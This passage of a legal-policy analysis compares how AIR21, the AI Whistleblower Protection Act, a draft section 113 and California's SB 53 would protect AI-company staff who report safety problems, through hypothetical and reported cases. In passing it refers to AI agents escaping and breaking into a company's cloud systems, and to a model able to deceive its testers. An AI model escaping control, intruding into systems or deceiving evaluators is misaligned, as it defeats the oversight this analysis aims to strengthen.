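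AIR21 protects a mechanic who reports a skipped inspection step, but an AIR21-style test would not protect an employee who reports that an AI developer broke its own safety framework, because no federal agency has accepted that framework.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help only if she could present the skipped test as a kind of wrongdoing the Act covers. She might argue that the company defrauded customers by breaking its promise, or that it failed to respond to a danger, since the Hugging Face breach proved that models can escape and nobody had checked whether this one could. The company would reply that a missing test is not evidence of danger, particularly if its earlier models had passed. Her case would be stronger if an earlier version had come close to failing.

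Section 113 would give the release engineer a simple claim, because the draft makes following the framework a federal duty. Lawyers would argue about what the framework required. If the promise said "where appropriate," the company could say it had judged the test inappropriate for a minor update. She would probably be protected even if the company was right, because a release engineer could reasonably read the sentence as a promise to run the test.

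The skipped test also violates SB 53, but protection for reporting it depends on the employee's job. SB 53 would protect a safety researcher, who is a covered employee. The release engineer probably is not, and would have to rely on section 1102.5.

A whistleblower would also have to choose carefully whom to tell. If she wrote to her senator about a breach of SB 53, her report might fall outside both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and SB 53. Telling the state Attorney General would be safer.

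An engineer at a developer too small for SB 53 to require a safety framework could still report that the company's published promise violated the law's ban on misleading statements. The company would have a defense if it had made the promise in good faith and reasonably expected to keep it, so her report would be stronger if the company had left the promise up after deciding to drop the promised test.

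### Selective results and an outside evaluator

In another hypothetical case, a developer tests ten times whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The model gives useful help in three tests. The developer sends a federal regulator only the other seven results and writes that the model showed no dangerous ability. An evaluator at an independent testing firm, who ran some of the tests, notices the omission and tells the regulator.

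Federal criminal law forbids knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency, and the sentence about the model's abilities looks false. The case would be harder if the developer had sent the seven results without comment, since courts generally treat silence as a crime only when the law required disclosure. The outcome could then depend on what the regulator had requested. Sending seven would be a false answer to a request for all results, but the company could argue that the seven satisfied a request for "representative" results.

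The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and section 113 would both cover the content of this report, because they include AI-related breaches of general federal law. Under an AIR21-style test, lawyers could disagree about whether a law against lying to any agency counts as a law on AI safety. SB 53 fits the facts best because it forbids "misleading" statements as well as false ones, and seven accurate results can mislead when a company leaves out three bad ones.

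A developer's employee who reported the omission would therefore have a good claim under most of these laws, but the evaluator probably would not, because he works for a different employer.

Gitau and colleagues add that testing organizations often work with developers through partnerships instead of paid contracts, which makes their evaluators even less like the developer's contractors. Yet these evaluators are well placed to see selective reporting, tests designed to understate a model's abilities, and releases that go ahead despite alarming results.

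A developer can retaliate against an outside evaluator without affecting his job, because it controls his access. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, and said they would publish the terms of their work. Senator Blumenthal's office, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that OpenAI had dictated those terms, given the groups data from only one week of the operation and limited their access in other ways. If a developer dislikes what an evaluator tells a regulator, it can give his organization less access next time, or none.

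AIR21 partly addresses this problem by covering employees of contractors that do safety-sensitive work. If Congress copied its list of employers, a testing firm could not fire an evaluator for reporting a developer. However, the firm might have to meet the legal definition of a contractor, which could exclude unpaid partnerships.

Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Grassley helped write the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Gitau and colleagues, he and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's private contractors.

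*Lawson* would help an evaluator whose own firm fired him, since the workers in that case were suing their own employer, but it would not help much if the developer cut off his access. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to address both situations by covering anyone a developer has given access to a private AI system under a written agreement, and by extending the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work under a contract. They would also let evaluators sue in federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department did not suit their situation. Protecting "persons" and not just individuals, as the False Claims Act does, could give the testing organization itself a claim.

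### The researchers who talked to METR

In the fall of 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which raised the reverse question of what protects an employee who talks to an evaluator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni thinks OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

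Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that Balesni was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes.

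METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not one of the government bodies that can receive a report under AIR21 or the AI bills. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act also protects reports to people at the company whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate misconduct. Korbak could argue that OpenAI had brought METR in to do that. OpenAI probably has the better argument, which is that METR was independent and had no authority over the company because it saw only what the company allowed.

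Section 113 might be more useful to a researcher who warns an outside group such as METR. Robert MacLean could speak to a reporter because the law on government employees protects "any disclosure" of a danger, whoever hears it. If section 113 applies that law to private companies, the researcher could argue that he may also choose whom to tell. The company would reply that section 113 has its own list of recipients, which would be nearly pointless if employees could ignore it. The section also requires the disclosure to be lawful, and the two sides would probably dispute whether breaking a confidentiality agreement makes it unlawful.

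Balesni's conversations inside OpenAI are more likely to be protected. Koch reports that Balesni had worked with senior executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to humans. If Balesni told them that losing the ability to understand AI reasoning would be dangerous and that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent it, he could rely on those conversations under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Wang's email was not a warning, so she would have to identify another report and show that it contributed to her dismissal.

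All three then posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups saying that the company's account of the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely. The AI bill covers former employees, so it might protect them from later reprisals for what they told the oversight groups, but it would not protect them for saying the same things publicly.

### A lawful release that would hurt people

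The last hypothetical case involves a model that gives medical advice. A safety researcher finds that in 40 of 10,000 test conversations it recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug. She estimates that these errors will kill about a dozen people a year. Her managers read her report, add a line telling users to consult a doctor, and decide to release the model. No law forbids the release. She objects again and they fire her.

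Like the mechanic with the exhausting but legal night schedule, she has reported no violation, so an AIR21-style test would not protect her.

She would have a strong claim under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. She has identified a particular fault, measured how often it happens and explained how it would kill people, so the danger is specific and hardly speculative. The company would rely on the line about consulting a doctor, and might have an expert testify that this line would prevent most of the deaths. If she had evidence that users ignore such warnings, a judge would probably find it reasonable for her to think the response was inadequate.

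The answer could change if the company had responded better. If it had retrained the model, cut the error rate from 40 in 10,000 to one in 10,000, and published the remaining risk, she might still think one error was too many. Reasonable researchers could disagree about whether the response was appropriate, so she might still be protected, but the company would have a serious argument. If Section 113 covers danger, the company's response would matter less, and the company would argue instead that the danger was no longer substantial.

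SB 53 would not protect her, even though she works on safety and has good evidence. A dozen deaths a year are too few to count as a catastrophe under the law, and bad medical advice is not one of the kinds of catastrophe it lists. In New York or Illinois, the general whistleblower laws would probably protect her.

### The answers compared

The table gives the likely result for each warning. "Arguable" means that a court could reasonably go either way.

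| Warning | AIR21-style test | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft, section 113 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer says OpenAI should stop a test after the June 27 alert (reported events, hypothetical engineer) | Probably not, because no AI safety rule required it | Probably, if she reasonably thought the response inadequate | Yes, if the reference to the law on government employees works | Arguable, depending on her job and the scale of the danger |
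| An executive objects to adult mode (reported) | Probably not | Arguable, depending on how specific the danger was and how OpenAI responded | Arguable, depending on the reference and how specific the danger was | No |
| A release engineer reports that her company skipped a promised test (hypothetical) | No | Only as fraud or as a failure to respond to a danger | Yes, at a large developer | Probably not, but section 1102.5 would cover her |
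| An outside evaluator reports selective results (hypothetical) | Arguable, on both the content and his employer | Content covered, but probably not the evaluator | Content covered, but probably not the evaluator | Content covered, but not the evaluator |
| A safety researcher objects to a lawful but dangerous release (hypothetical) | No | Probably, if she reasonably thought the response inadequate | Yes, if the reference works | No |

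If Congress passed new rules for AI developers, some answers under the AIR21-style test would change even without a whistleblower law written for AI. A federal duty to follow published frameworks would protect the release engineer. A rule requiring developers to give regulators complete test results would make the evaluator's report much easier to fit within the test. The researcher who objected to the medical model would be protected only if a rule barred its release.

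## Would AIR21's complaint procedure work for AI companies?

A worker whose warning the law covers still has to bring a claim and win it. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, she would use a modified version of the complaint procedure in subsection (b) of AIR21, which aviation workers have used since 2000. The procedure costs a worker little, and its burdens of proof favor her. But it is slow, and Congress designed it for an industry that already had a safety regulator.

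### One claim from start to finish

Suppose that on March 1 the airline fired the mechanic who reported the skipped step in a landing gear inspection. Under AIR21, she has 90 days, until May 30, to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. She does not need a lawyer, and someone else can file for her. OSHA must then tell the airline and the FAA what she alleges and what evidence she has. The airline can answer in writing and present statements from witnesses.

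After receiving a complaint, OSHA has 60 days to investigate it and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If there is, OSHA issues a preliminary order for reinstatement, back pay and compensation. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. If neither does, the order becomes final and no court can review it. An objection does not suspend the reinstatement, so the airline is supposed to take the worker back while it fights the case. OSHA has similar powers in other industries. In April 2026 it ordered a New Mexico company to reinstate an inspector who had raised safety concerns about a gas pipeline, according to OSHA's *Department of Labor finds New Mexico company wrongfully fired inspector* (2026).

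A preliminary order to reinstate a worker may be hard to enforce. Subsection (b) lets the Labor Department or the worker sue an employer that disobeys an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which covers final orders, but OSHA issues preliminary orders under paragraph (2). An employer could therefore argue that no court can make it take the worker back until the case is over.

After the hearing, the Labor Department has 120 days to issue a final order, and the losing side has 60 days to appeal to a federal appeals court. The order stays in effect during an appeal unless the court suspends it. If the airline disobeys the final order, the FAA can fine it. The FAA gained this power recently; under the 2023 edition of the U.S. Code, only the Labor Department and the worker could enforce the order. A worker who files a frivolous complaint can owe at most $1,000 toward the employer's legal fees.

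### What each side has to prove

The burdens of proof apply at two stages. OSHA must dismiss the complaint without investigating unless the mechanic makes a basic showing that her report contributed to her dismissal. It must also stop if the airline presents clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. At the hearing, the judge decides the same two questions using all the evidence.

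Suppose the airline's records show that the mechanic was late six times and include an email in which her manager recommends firing her for lateness and adds that she "keeps complaining about inspections." The email should be enough to show that her report contributed to her firing, even if lateness mattered more. The airline then has to prove that it would have fired her for six late arrivals without the report. It may succeed if it has fired other mechanics for the same record, but it will probably lose if it only warned them.

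An AI company would often have trouble producing that kind of comparison. A research team may have only a few people, each with a different job, and managers judge their work partly on taste. Because the employer has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the complaint, the lack of comparable cases counts against the company.

The company would have a stronger case if it could show that the employee broke a confidentiality rule. OpenAI gave that reason for firing the three safety researchers in the fall of 2026. If a researcher copies files to her personal laptop and then sends a protected letter to the Senate, the company can say it fired her for the copying, and it may have fired others for the same thing.

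To make it easier for a worker to show that her report contributed to her employer's action against her, Gitau and colleagues want a rebuttable presumption of retaliation whenever the employer acts within 90 days of a protected report, as California's SB 497 provides. The researcher fired on Tuesday for a warning she gave on Monday would gain little from this, because the timing is already good evidence. It would do more for someone who gets a bad review two months after a warning and loses her job a week later. An employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day.

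### How long cases take

OSHA often misses the deadlines. The Labor Department's inspector general audited 75 whistleblower investigations in Region IX, which includes California and is where most frontier AI workers would file. Whistleblower Network News' *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems* reports that 66 of them missed the legal deadline, by an average of 634 days. In 72 of the 75, investigators made errors in at least one of eight essential steps, most often supervisory review and contacting the person who complained. The audit is some years old and covers every whistleblower law that OSHA enforces, so AIR21 cases may do better or worse.

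If OSHA misses its deadline for issuing findings, the worker's claim does not end. J. J. Keller's *Whistleblower Protection Program* (2024) explains that OSHA can still issue them late because the time limits are only instructions to the agency. This is fairer to the worker than ending her claim, but it also means OSHA faces no penalty for delay.

Official figures on the later stages are older. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that Labor Department judges took about nine months on average to complete a case in fiscal year 2007. Appeals to the Administrative Review Board took from 30 days to more than five years, and the Board's data were unreliable. Workers won a minority of the cases closed that year. These figures and the audit's cover different years and laws, so combining them is crude, but it suggests that a worker whose investigation runs late could wait more than two and a half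 years for a judge's decision.

Some complainants wait far longer. John Barnett, the Boeing whistleblower, was seven years into his AIR21 case when he died. Craig Watts, a farmer who raised chickens under contract for Perdue, filed a complaint under a food safety law in February 2015, and the Labor Department scheduled his hearing for April 2025. Perdue then stopped the hearing by suing (The Dissenter, *Court Rejects Perdue's Effort To Dismantle Whistleblower Review*).

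OSHA's workload makes improvement unlikely. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, OSHA's whistleblower staff has about 114 full-time employees. They docketed 3,352 complaints in 2025, up from an average of 3,027 a year between 2018 and 2023. That is about 29 new complaints per employee. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the program's funding by 25.9 percent in fiscal year 2027, according to ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts*, although the Senate blocked most of the OSHA cuts proposed the year before. The AI bill would add complaints from any business that uses AI, but its text includes no money for more investigators.

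Back pay can't fully compensate an AI researcher for delay in resolving her complaint. Three years after her dismissal, the model she worried about will probably be obsolete, her team may no longer exist, and she may be reinstated to work she doesn't know.

### What the AI bill changes

The bill before the U.S. Congress uses AIR21's procedure and burdens of proof for complaints to the Labor Department, but differs from AIR21 on the points in this table.

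| | AIR21 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the complaint | The employer and the FAA | The employer and anyone else named in it |
| Moving the case to a federal trial court | Not available | Available to the worker after 180 days without a final decision |
| Jury | No | Yes, in federal court |
| Back pay | The amount lost | Twice the amount lost, with interest |
| Forced arbitration | Not mentioned | Banned |

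The right to move to federal court would help most workers with contested cases, even if the Labor Department became much faster. AIR21 allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 for a final order after the hearing. That is 210 days, not counting the hearing itself, so the department could meet every deadline and still take more than 180 days. The employer cannot move the case, and the worker loses the right to do so only if her own bad faith caused the delay.

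A worker can use this right as a bargaining tool. She can let OSHA investigate at public expense, then decide after seeing its findings whether to stay in the Labor Department process or go to court. A company willing to spend four years before a Labor Department judge may settle sooner if a jury might hear about its safety record. Either side can ask for a jury, though, and jurors may side with a company that says it caught an employee leaking secrets.

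The bill applies AIR21's burdens of proof to complaints "filed with the Secretary of Labor", but its paragraph on court actions does not mention burdens. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also borrows AIR21's procedure, expressly applies the same burdens in court. A company could argue that Congress left them out of the bill on purpose, and that a researcher who goes to court must meet a harder test, such as proving that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. She would answer that the rules should not change, because the court is taking over the same complaint. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence that applies the same burdens in court.

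Doubling back pay mainly helps people who stay out of work, as someone the industry regards as a troublemaker might. Courts usually subtract what a worker earned elsewhere, so doubling would add little for a researcher whom a rival hires within a month.

Unlike AIR21, the bill bans forced arbitration. Employment contracts often require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator, usually in confidence and without a jury. Under subsection (c) of the bill, such a term could not stop a worker from going to the Labor Department or to court.

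### Ninety days or six years

The bill's time limits are confusing, and a worker who misreads them could lose her claim. The bill bars a court action more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker learned or should have learned the facts, and in every case after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as the time limit for claims under the bill, giving a worker six years from the retaliation or three from discovering the facts, whichever is later, up to ten years.

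Those limits apply only to court actions, and a worker cannot start in court. She must first file a complaint with the Labor Department and wait 180 days. The bill puts that complaint under "the rules and procedures set forth in section 42121(b)", which include AIR21's 90-day deadline. On this reading, a researcher fired on March 1 who consults a lawyer in July has already missed the deadline and cannot use the six-year limit for court actions.

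One argument for the longer reading is that judges prefer not to interpret a clause in a way that gives it almost no effect. If everyone must file within 90 days, few people would need six years to decide whether to go to court. The clock that starts when the worker discovers the facts would be even odder, since she must have known enough to complain within three months.

The text favors the shorter deadline of 90 days. The bill changes the notice sentence next to that limit in AIR21 but leaves the limit alone. When Congress makes one exception to a borrowed procedure, courts usually assume that it did not mean to make others. Congress has also written a separate deadline into a law before, as in Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives workers 180 days to file the first complaint. A cautious lawyer would tell every client to file within 90 days, but a worker without a lawyer might see the six years in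 the bill and assume that is the deadline.

AIR21's 90-day deadline for complaints suits some forms of retaliation better than others. An employee knows the day she is dismissed, but she may not learn for months that her old company has warned other laboratories against hiring her. Under AIR21's text, the 90 days start when the violation occurs, not when she finds out. Each new act of retaliation has its own deadline, so a researcher who missed the deadline for her dismissal could still complain if the company later canceled her vested equity because of her report.

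### Who would hear about the danger

When a mechanic files an AIR21 complaint, the Labor Department must notify the FAA, so the FAA learns of the alleged safety problem even if she never contacts it. The AI bill instead requires notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer". The department would have a written account of a possible danger but no duty to pass it on to a safety regulator.

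Suppose OpenAI had fired the hypothetical infrastructure engineer the day after she told her manager in June that the company should stop its cyberattack test, and she had filed a complaint within a week. Under AIR21's rule, a regulator would have had her account of the June 27 alert before July 19, when the agents broke further into the company's own cloud systems. Under the bill, only the Labor Department and OpenAI, which already knew about the alert, would have had her account.

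She could send the same account to a regulator herself, and the bill would protect that report. But as of December 2026, federal law doesn't make it obvious whom she should tell. No agency licenses frontier AI developers or can order a model out of use, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. The Commerce Department could take the role if Congress passed one of the frontier AI bills from late 2026, all of which would put a regulator there. For a while, state officials such as California's Attorney General or the Illinois emergency management agency might be best placed to receive her report.

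Requiring notice to one named agency would work less well in this bill than in AIR21, because the bill also covers hospitals, banks and airlines. A complaint about diagnostic software, for example, belongs with a medical regulator. Congress could instead require notice to "the appropriate regulatory official", a phrase the bill already uses in its list of people who may receive a report. The Labor Department would then have to identify that official for each complaint. The department could probably share complaints without new legislation, but it is short of investigators and may not take on the work unless required to.

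Companies would object that a complaint about a dangerous model may describe how to get around its safeguards, and that each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. This is a reason to send the notice to few people and restrict access to it, but a weak reason not to send it at all, since the FRONTIER Act would already have the Commerce Department handle confidential reports of the same kind.

The lack of an AI regulator also affects the dispute over retaliation. The FAA can submit its views on an AIR21 case, which helps an OSHA investigator judge whether a mechanic's worry was reasonable. An investigator with a complaint about a model's ability to deceive its testers would have to rely on the worker, the company and any experts they hired. The FAA can also fine an employer that disobeys a final order. The AI bill borrows that provision too, and read literally, it would have the Labor Secretary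 consult the head of the FAA about a disobedient AI company. No court would read this as letting the FAA fine OpenAI, so AI companies would in effect not face this penalty.

### California's route through the courts

SB 53 lets an employee sue in state court without first complaining to an agency. Its main advantage over AIR21 is that she can get help sooner. She can petition a California court for a temporary order, and under the text in Counsel Stack, the judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. OSHA applies the same threshold to preliminary reinstatement, but only after it has investigated, and investigations in Region IX have often taken years.

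Unusually, the judge must also consider how the case might frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in effect if the company appeals. The company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to her claim.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add court orders of this kind to the federal bill, and they point out that federal mine safety law already provides for such orders. The orders would help a researcher who wants to stay in her job more than doubled back pay would, and they would avoid the doubt about whether courts can enforce OSHA's preliminary orders.

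Going to court also has drawbacks. An employee needs a lawyer from the start, and SB 53 reimburses her legal fees only if she wins. No public investigator collects emails or interviews managers for her. SB 53 does not ban arbitration agreements, and federal arbitration law generally overrides state bans, so a developer whose contracts require arbitration might keep an SB 53 claim out of court. Congress can limit its own arbitration law, as the AI bill would.

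### Stock, visas and confidentiality agreements

Airline mechanics are paid mainly in wages, and AIR21's remedies reflect that. AI researchers receive much of their pay in equity that vests over several years, and they lose the unvested part if they leave. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity.

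The bill doubles "back pay" without defining it. Gitau and colleagues think it would probably let a worker recover equity she had already earned, and would likely cover unvested equity too. But they warn that courts have often called such losses speculative, and one California court held that stock options are not wages.

How a court treats lost stock can more than double an award. A researcher with a salary of $250,000 and $300,000 of stock vesting each year might win her case after two years without work. If only her salary counts, doubled back pay comes to $1 million. If the court treats the lost stock as ordinary damages, she gets $1.6 million. If the stock is part of back pay, the court doubles that too and she gets $2.2 million, before interest and any change in the share price. She cannot know which amount she would get when she decides whether to speak. Gitau and colleagues would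 write equity into the definition of back pay.

Reinstatement could solve part of this problem by restarting her vesting schedule, and AIR21 requires an employer to restore the "terms, conditions, and privileges" of the job. But reinstatement helps only if she is willing to return to a company that fired her.

A researcher who is dismissed may also lose her right to live in the country. Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on an employer's sponsorship, most often the H-1B for skilled workers. Someone who loses an H-1B job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. OSHA's investigation alone is supposed to take up to 60 days. If the researcher has to leave the United States before OSHA reaches a decision, an order to reinstate her may be of little use.

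The bill bans discrimination in the terms of employment but does not mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues propose treating it as retaliation when an employer withdraws a visa petition because of a protected report. A worker whose immigration status was at risk could then get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. Because she would get this protection before winning her case, opponents could say that it invites weak complaints from people who mainly want more time in the country. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring a credible showing, based on documents, that she made a report and that her employer then acted against her.

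Confidentiality agreements pose a different problem, because they can keep people quiet without anyone being punished. AIR21's procedure starts only after an employer has punished somebody. A researcher who believes her contract forbids her to write to Congress will not write, so she will have no dismissal to complain about. The AI bill would make such a contract unenforceable against a protected report, but this would help only workers who knew about the law and trusted it.

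Gitau and colleagues suggest copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede people from reporting to the commission. The commission can enforce the rule against a contract's wording even when the contract has not stopped anyone from reporting. That works because the commission has its own enforcement staff and looks for such terms. The Labor Department mostly waits for individual complaints, so a ban on restrictive agreements would need someone to police it, unless workers could challenge the contracts themselves, as SB 53 allows.

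### Can the Labor Department still decide these cases?

Employers have begun to argue that the Constitution forbids the Labor Department from deciding whistleblower cases. They rely on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because the Seventh Amendment gave the accused a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains that this right has an exception for "public rights", which are matters that Congress may assign to an agency. The Supreme Court has never fully defined the exception, and lower courts disagree about its limits.

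Some appeals courts ask whether Congress has repackaged an old common law claim or created something new. Using that test, the Third Circuit let the FAA fine companies that break its detailed rules on shipping hazardous materials by air. It ruled against the Labor Department, which had penalized a farm for breaking its agreements with foreign workers, because the case resembled a lawsuit for breach of contract.

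This test could favor either side in a whistleblower case. Common law generally let employers fire at-will workers for complaining about safety, so a ban on doing so is new, which favors the Labor Department. But the worker is one private party seeking lost pay from another, as in a contract case, which favors the employers.

*NC Judge Rebuffs Perdue's DOL Whistleblower Challenge* (Fowler, 2026) reports that a North Carolina federal court rejected Perdue's version of the argument in March 2026. Judge Louise Flanagan reasoned that the company had no right to a jury because back pay and compensation restore what the worker lost, whereas *Jarkesy* concerned fines that punish.

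That reasoning would protect AIR21 better than it would protect the AI bill. If a researcher receives twice the pay she lost, a company could call the extra pay a punishment. The fine that Gitau and colleagues want the Labor Secretary to be able to impose, up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, would be much easier to challenge. Measures that make the law a better deterrent also make it harder to justify having an agency judge decide the cases. Congress could avoid most of this conflict by leaving the doubled pay and any fines to the federal courts.

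In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further than *Jarkesy*. It held in *Intuit v. FTC* that a claim involving private rights belongs in federal court even when the agency only orders a company to stop doing something. If other courts agreed, the Labor Department could no longer defend its procedure by arguing that the remedies are restorative. The Congressional Research Service discusses no appeals court rulings from the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

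Employers also object that Labor Department judges are too well protected from dismissal by the president. The Justice Department stopped defending those protections in February 2025, in a case brought by Comcast, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Ends Defense of In-House Judge in Comcast Whistleblower Case* (2025). Comcast still lost its bid to move the case to federal court that September. In December, a Texas judge provisionally accepted a similar argument from the gas company Kinder Morgan and halted a former employee's complaint while the company's challenge continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case* (2025). Even an employer that loses such a challenge may delay the worker's case by a year or more.

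In the farm case, *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* (2026), the Supreme Court is now considering whether the Labor Department may decide claims for money against employers who break the terms of a farm visa program. The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on November 10, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts sounded skeptical of the department, while its lawyer called a rule that penalties always belong in court "the nuclear option." Because the case concerns immigration as well as employment, the Court could rule narrowly, and its decision might not affect whistleblower law.

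The AI bill would survive a broad ruling better than AIR21 would. The Supreme Court held in 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*, that an agency may reach its own conclusions first as long as they bind nobody before a jury trial. OSHA could therefore probably still investigate complaints, and a researcher could take hers to a jury after 180 days. OSHA's preliminary reinstatement orders would be in more danger, because they are supposed to bind the employer immediately. The Congressional Research Service raises the option of letting parties move agency enforcement actions against them to federal court. A similar right for employers in whistleblower cases would answer most of the constitutional objection, but it would also let a wealthy AI company move every claim out of the cheaper forum on the first day. AIR21 gives mechanics no way to take their claims to a trial court, so if the Supreme Court ended the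 Labor Department's hearings, Congress would have to provide that option.
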